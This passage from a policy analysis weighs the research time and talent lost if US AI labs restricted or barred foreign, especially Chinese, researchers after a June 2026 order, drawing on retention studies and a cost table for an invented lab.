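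A study of computer scientists is more relevant to AI but provides weaker evidence. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent and found that nearly half had held their posts for seven years or less. The paper interprets this as a sign that US–China tensions had damaged the profession, especially its older members. It also reports that the group had grown by about 10% a year since 2000. At that rate, 49% of its members would have arrived in the last seven years even if nobody had left.

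No study appears to have measured how deemed-export rules affect hiring. The evidence consists of anecdotes, such as the Notre Dame director's account of turning down foreign applicants.

### Whether the results apply to lab staff

Of the 445 university scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms and disclosures. AI lab employees rarely depend on such grants, so this fear would affect them less. But a lab that asked its staff for detailed disclosures about relatives and foreign income could create a similar fear.

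A ban would damage a lab researcher's work more than the NIH investigations damaged the work of most life scientists, who could continue their research, because it would take away the model she works on. She would also have more places to go than they did. Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes a Beijing headhunter who approaches Chinese-born staff at companies including Google, Meta and Anthropic, sometimes with offers that match or exceed their Silicon Valley pay.

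The most relevant evidence on departures is Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions (41 of them at companies), ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The 87 had stayed through the China Initiative, long visa delays and the pandemic, which suggests that suspicion alone does not drive most established AI researchers away. But none of them had faced a lasting ban from their own work.

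Broader data also show high retention. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the publications of people who had earned science and engineering doctorates in the US since 1980. About 10% of those who stayed active in research left the US within five years and 25% within 15. In AI, between 20% and 30% left within 15 years. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites official data showing that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the US in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85% to 95% had stayed at least five years.

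The loss may be greater among people who never come. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay. If a proposed four-year limit on student visas had been in place, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen the United States, and another 31% said they probably would not have. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but students choosing a country have less to give up than an engineer with a house in San Francisco. A Singapore-based researcher quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects a similar split, with elite researchers still moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less.

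### Reactions to the June 2026 order

OpenAI objected to the order against its rival. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) relays his message from a report by The Information. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the argument, since a similar letter would have cut off its own foreign staff. Kwon also admitted the company did not yet know what the order meant for the rest of the industry.

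The same account describes foreign-born engineers at other companies as the people most worried by the order. It also mentions warnings that talent might move to places with lighter rules, such as Europe, but gives no numbers. Nobody appears to have published a count of foreign researchers who left a US lab, or turned down a job at one, because of the order. The order lasted only 18 days, so a small effect would be hard to find. The H-1B figures for Anthropic and OpenAI came out two days before the order, so they cannot show whether hiring has slowed since.

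Several prominent departures also came before it. Mint reports that Wu Yonghui, a Google vice president who helped develop the Gemini models, went to ByteDance, and that Yao Shunyu of OpenAI became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu stayed in the United States but left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

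### The case that the cost is worth paying

Supporters of tighter rules can also cite the retention figures. If 87 of 100 researchers stayed through years of suspicion, most would probably tolerate a control plan or a two-month wait for a licence, particularly at a lab that pays them very well. This is a good argument for moderate restrictions but a weaker one for a ban, because a researcher who stays in the country without access to the lab's models still cannot do her job.

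People who return home also take what they have learned with them. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who moved to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. The others included another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors. A supporter of a ban might say that the United States should not give future competitors such an education, let alone access to a frontier lab.

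Shvadron and colleagues looked at which countries' patents cite the work of US-trained scientists who emigrate. The US share of citations is about 70% for work published before they left and 50% for work published afterwards, while the share from the country they moved to rises from about 2% to 10%. American companies therefore continue to benefit more than the new country does. But these figures describe published science. A lab's training methods are secret, so if a researcher takes one to Beijing, patent citations won't show who benefited.

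A ban could keep new hires from learning a lab's methods, but if it covered existing staff, they would keep what they already knew and have a reason to take that knowledge to a foreign employer.

Dependence on foreign researchers is itself a risk, because other governments can stop them from leaving. 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*, relaying Bloomberg and others, reports that leading AI staff at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would need official permission to travel abroad from 15 September 2026. Beijing aimed to limit the loss of engineers to the United States. That risk is a reason to train more Americans, but a new doctoral student needs years to become useful to a lab, and barring the lab's current foreign staff would not shorten that time.

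Keeping Chinese researchers out would not necessarily hold China back either. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) concluded that the benefits of foreign talent and open research greatly outweigh the risks, and that the government should assess risk by project, not by researchers' demographics. That conclusion covers science and engineering in general, much of it meant for publication, so it applies less to the few people who can copy a lab's model weights.

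### What each tool would cost

The invented lab allows a rough comparison. A ban on access to unreleased models would affect 280 of its foreign staff, including 70 Chinese citizens. The comparison assumes that people kept from their main work lose half their output, and that a licence takes 62 days, the 2025 average. The last two rows again assume that security procedures take 5% of people's time.

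| Tool | Who loses time | Researcher-months lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all but released models | 280 foreign staff, all year | 1,680 |
| Licence for everyone using unreleased models, running sensitive evaluations or handling weights | 280 foreign staff, while they wait | About 285 |
| Same, but with partner nationals exempt | 70 Chinese citizens, while they wait | About 70 |
| Control plan, with licences only for controlled evaluations | 11 foreign evaluators while they wait; two permanently | About 23 |
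| Standing permission on the 2024 quantum terms | Compliance staff | Less than one, in paperwork |
| Vetting by ties | Anyone refused | 60 for every ten people refused |
| Access logs | People wrongly flagged | Few, unless staff avoid useful work |
| Strict security for those who handle weights | 100 people of all nationalities | 60 |
| Strict security for all technical staff | 1,000 people of all nationalities | 600 |

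The research time lost to licensing depends almost entirely on how long BIS takes. If applications from Chinese citizens took 120 days, the loss for the 70 would rise to about 140 months. If a rush of applications stretched every wait to a year, requiring licences for all 280 would take away as much research time in that year as a ban.

Resignations would add fairly little to the working time lost under a ban. If 28 of the 280 resigned on the first day and the lab replaced none of them, it would lose another 168 months, a tenth of what it was already losing. So even if most researchers stayed, the largest part of the loss would remain. The lab could reduce that part by giving foreign staff more work on released models, but only if it had enough such work worth doing. The table also leaves out people who would never apply because of the ban.

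The comparison depends on the share of technical staff who are foreign persons. If it were 15% instead of 40%, with the same mix of jobs, the lab would lose about 630 months under a ban, close to the 600 it would lose by imposing strict security on everyone.
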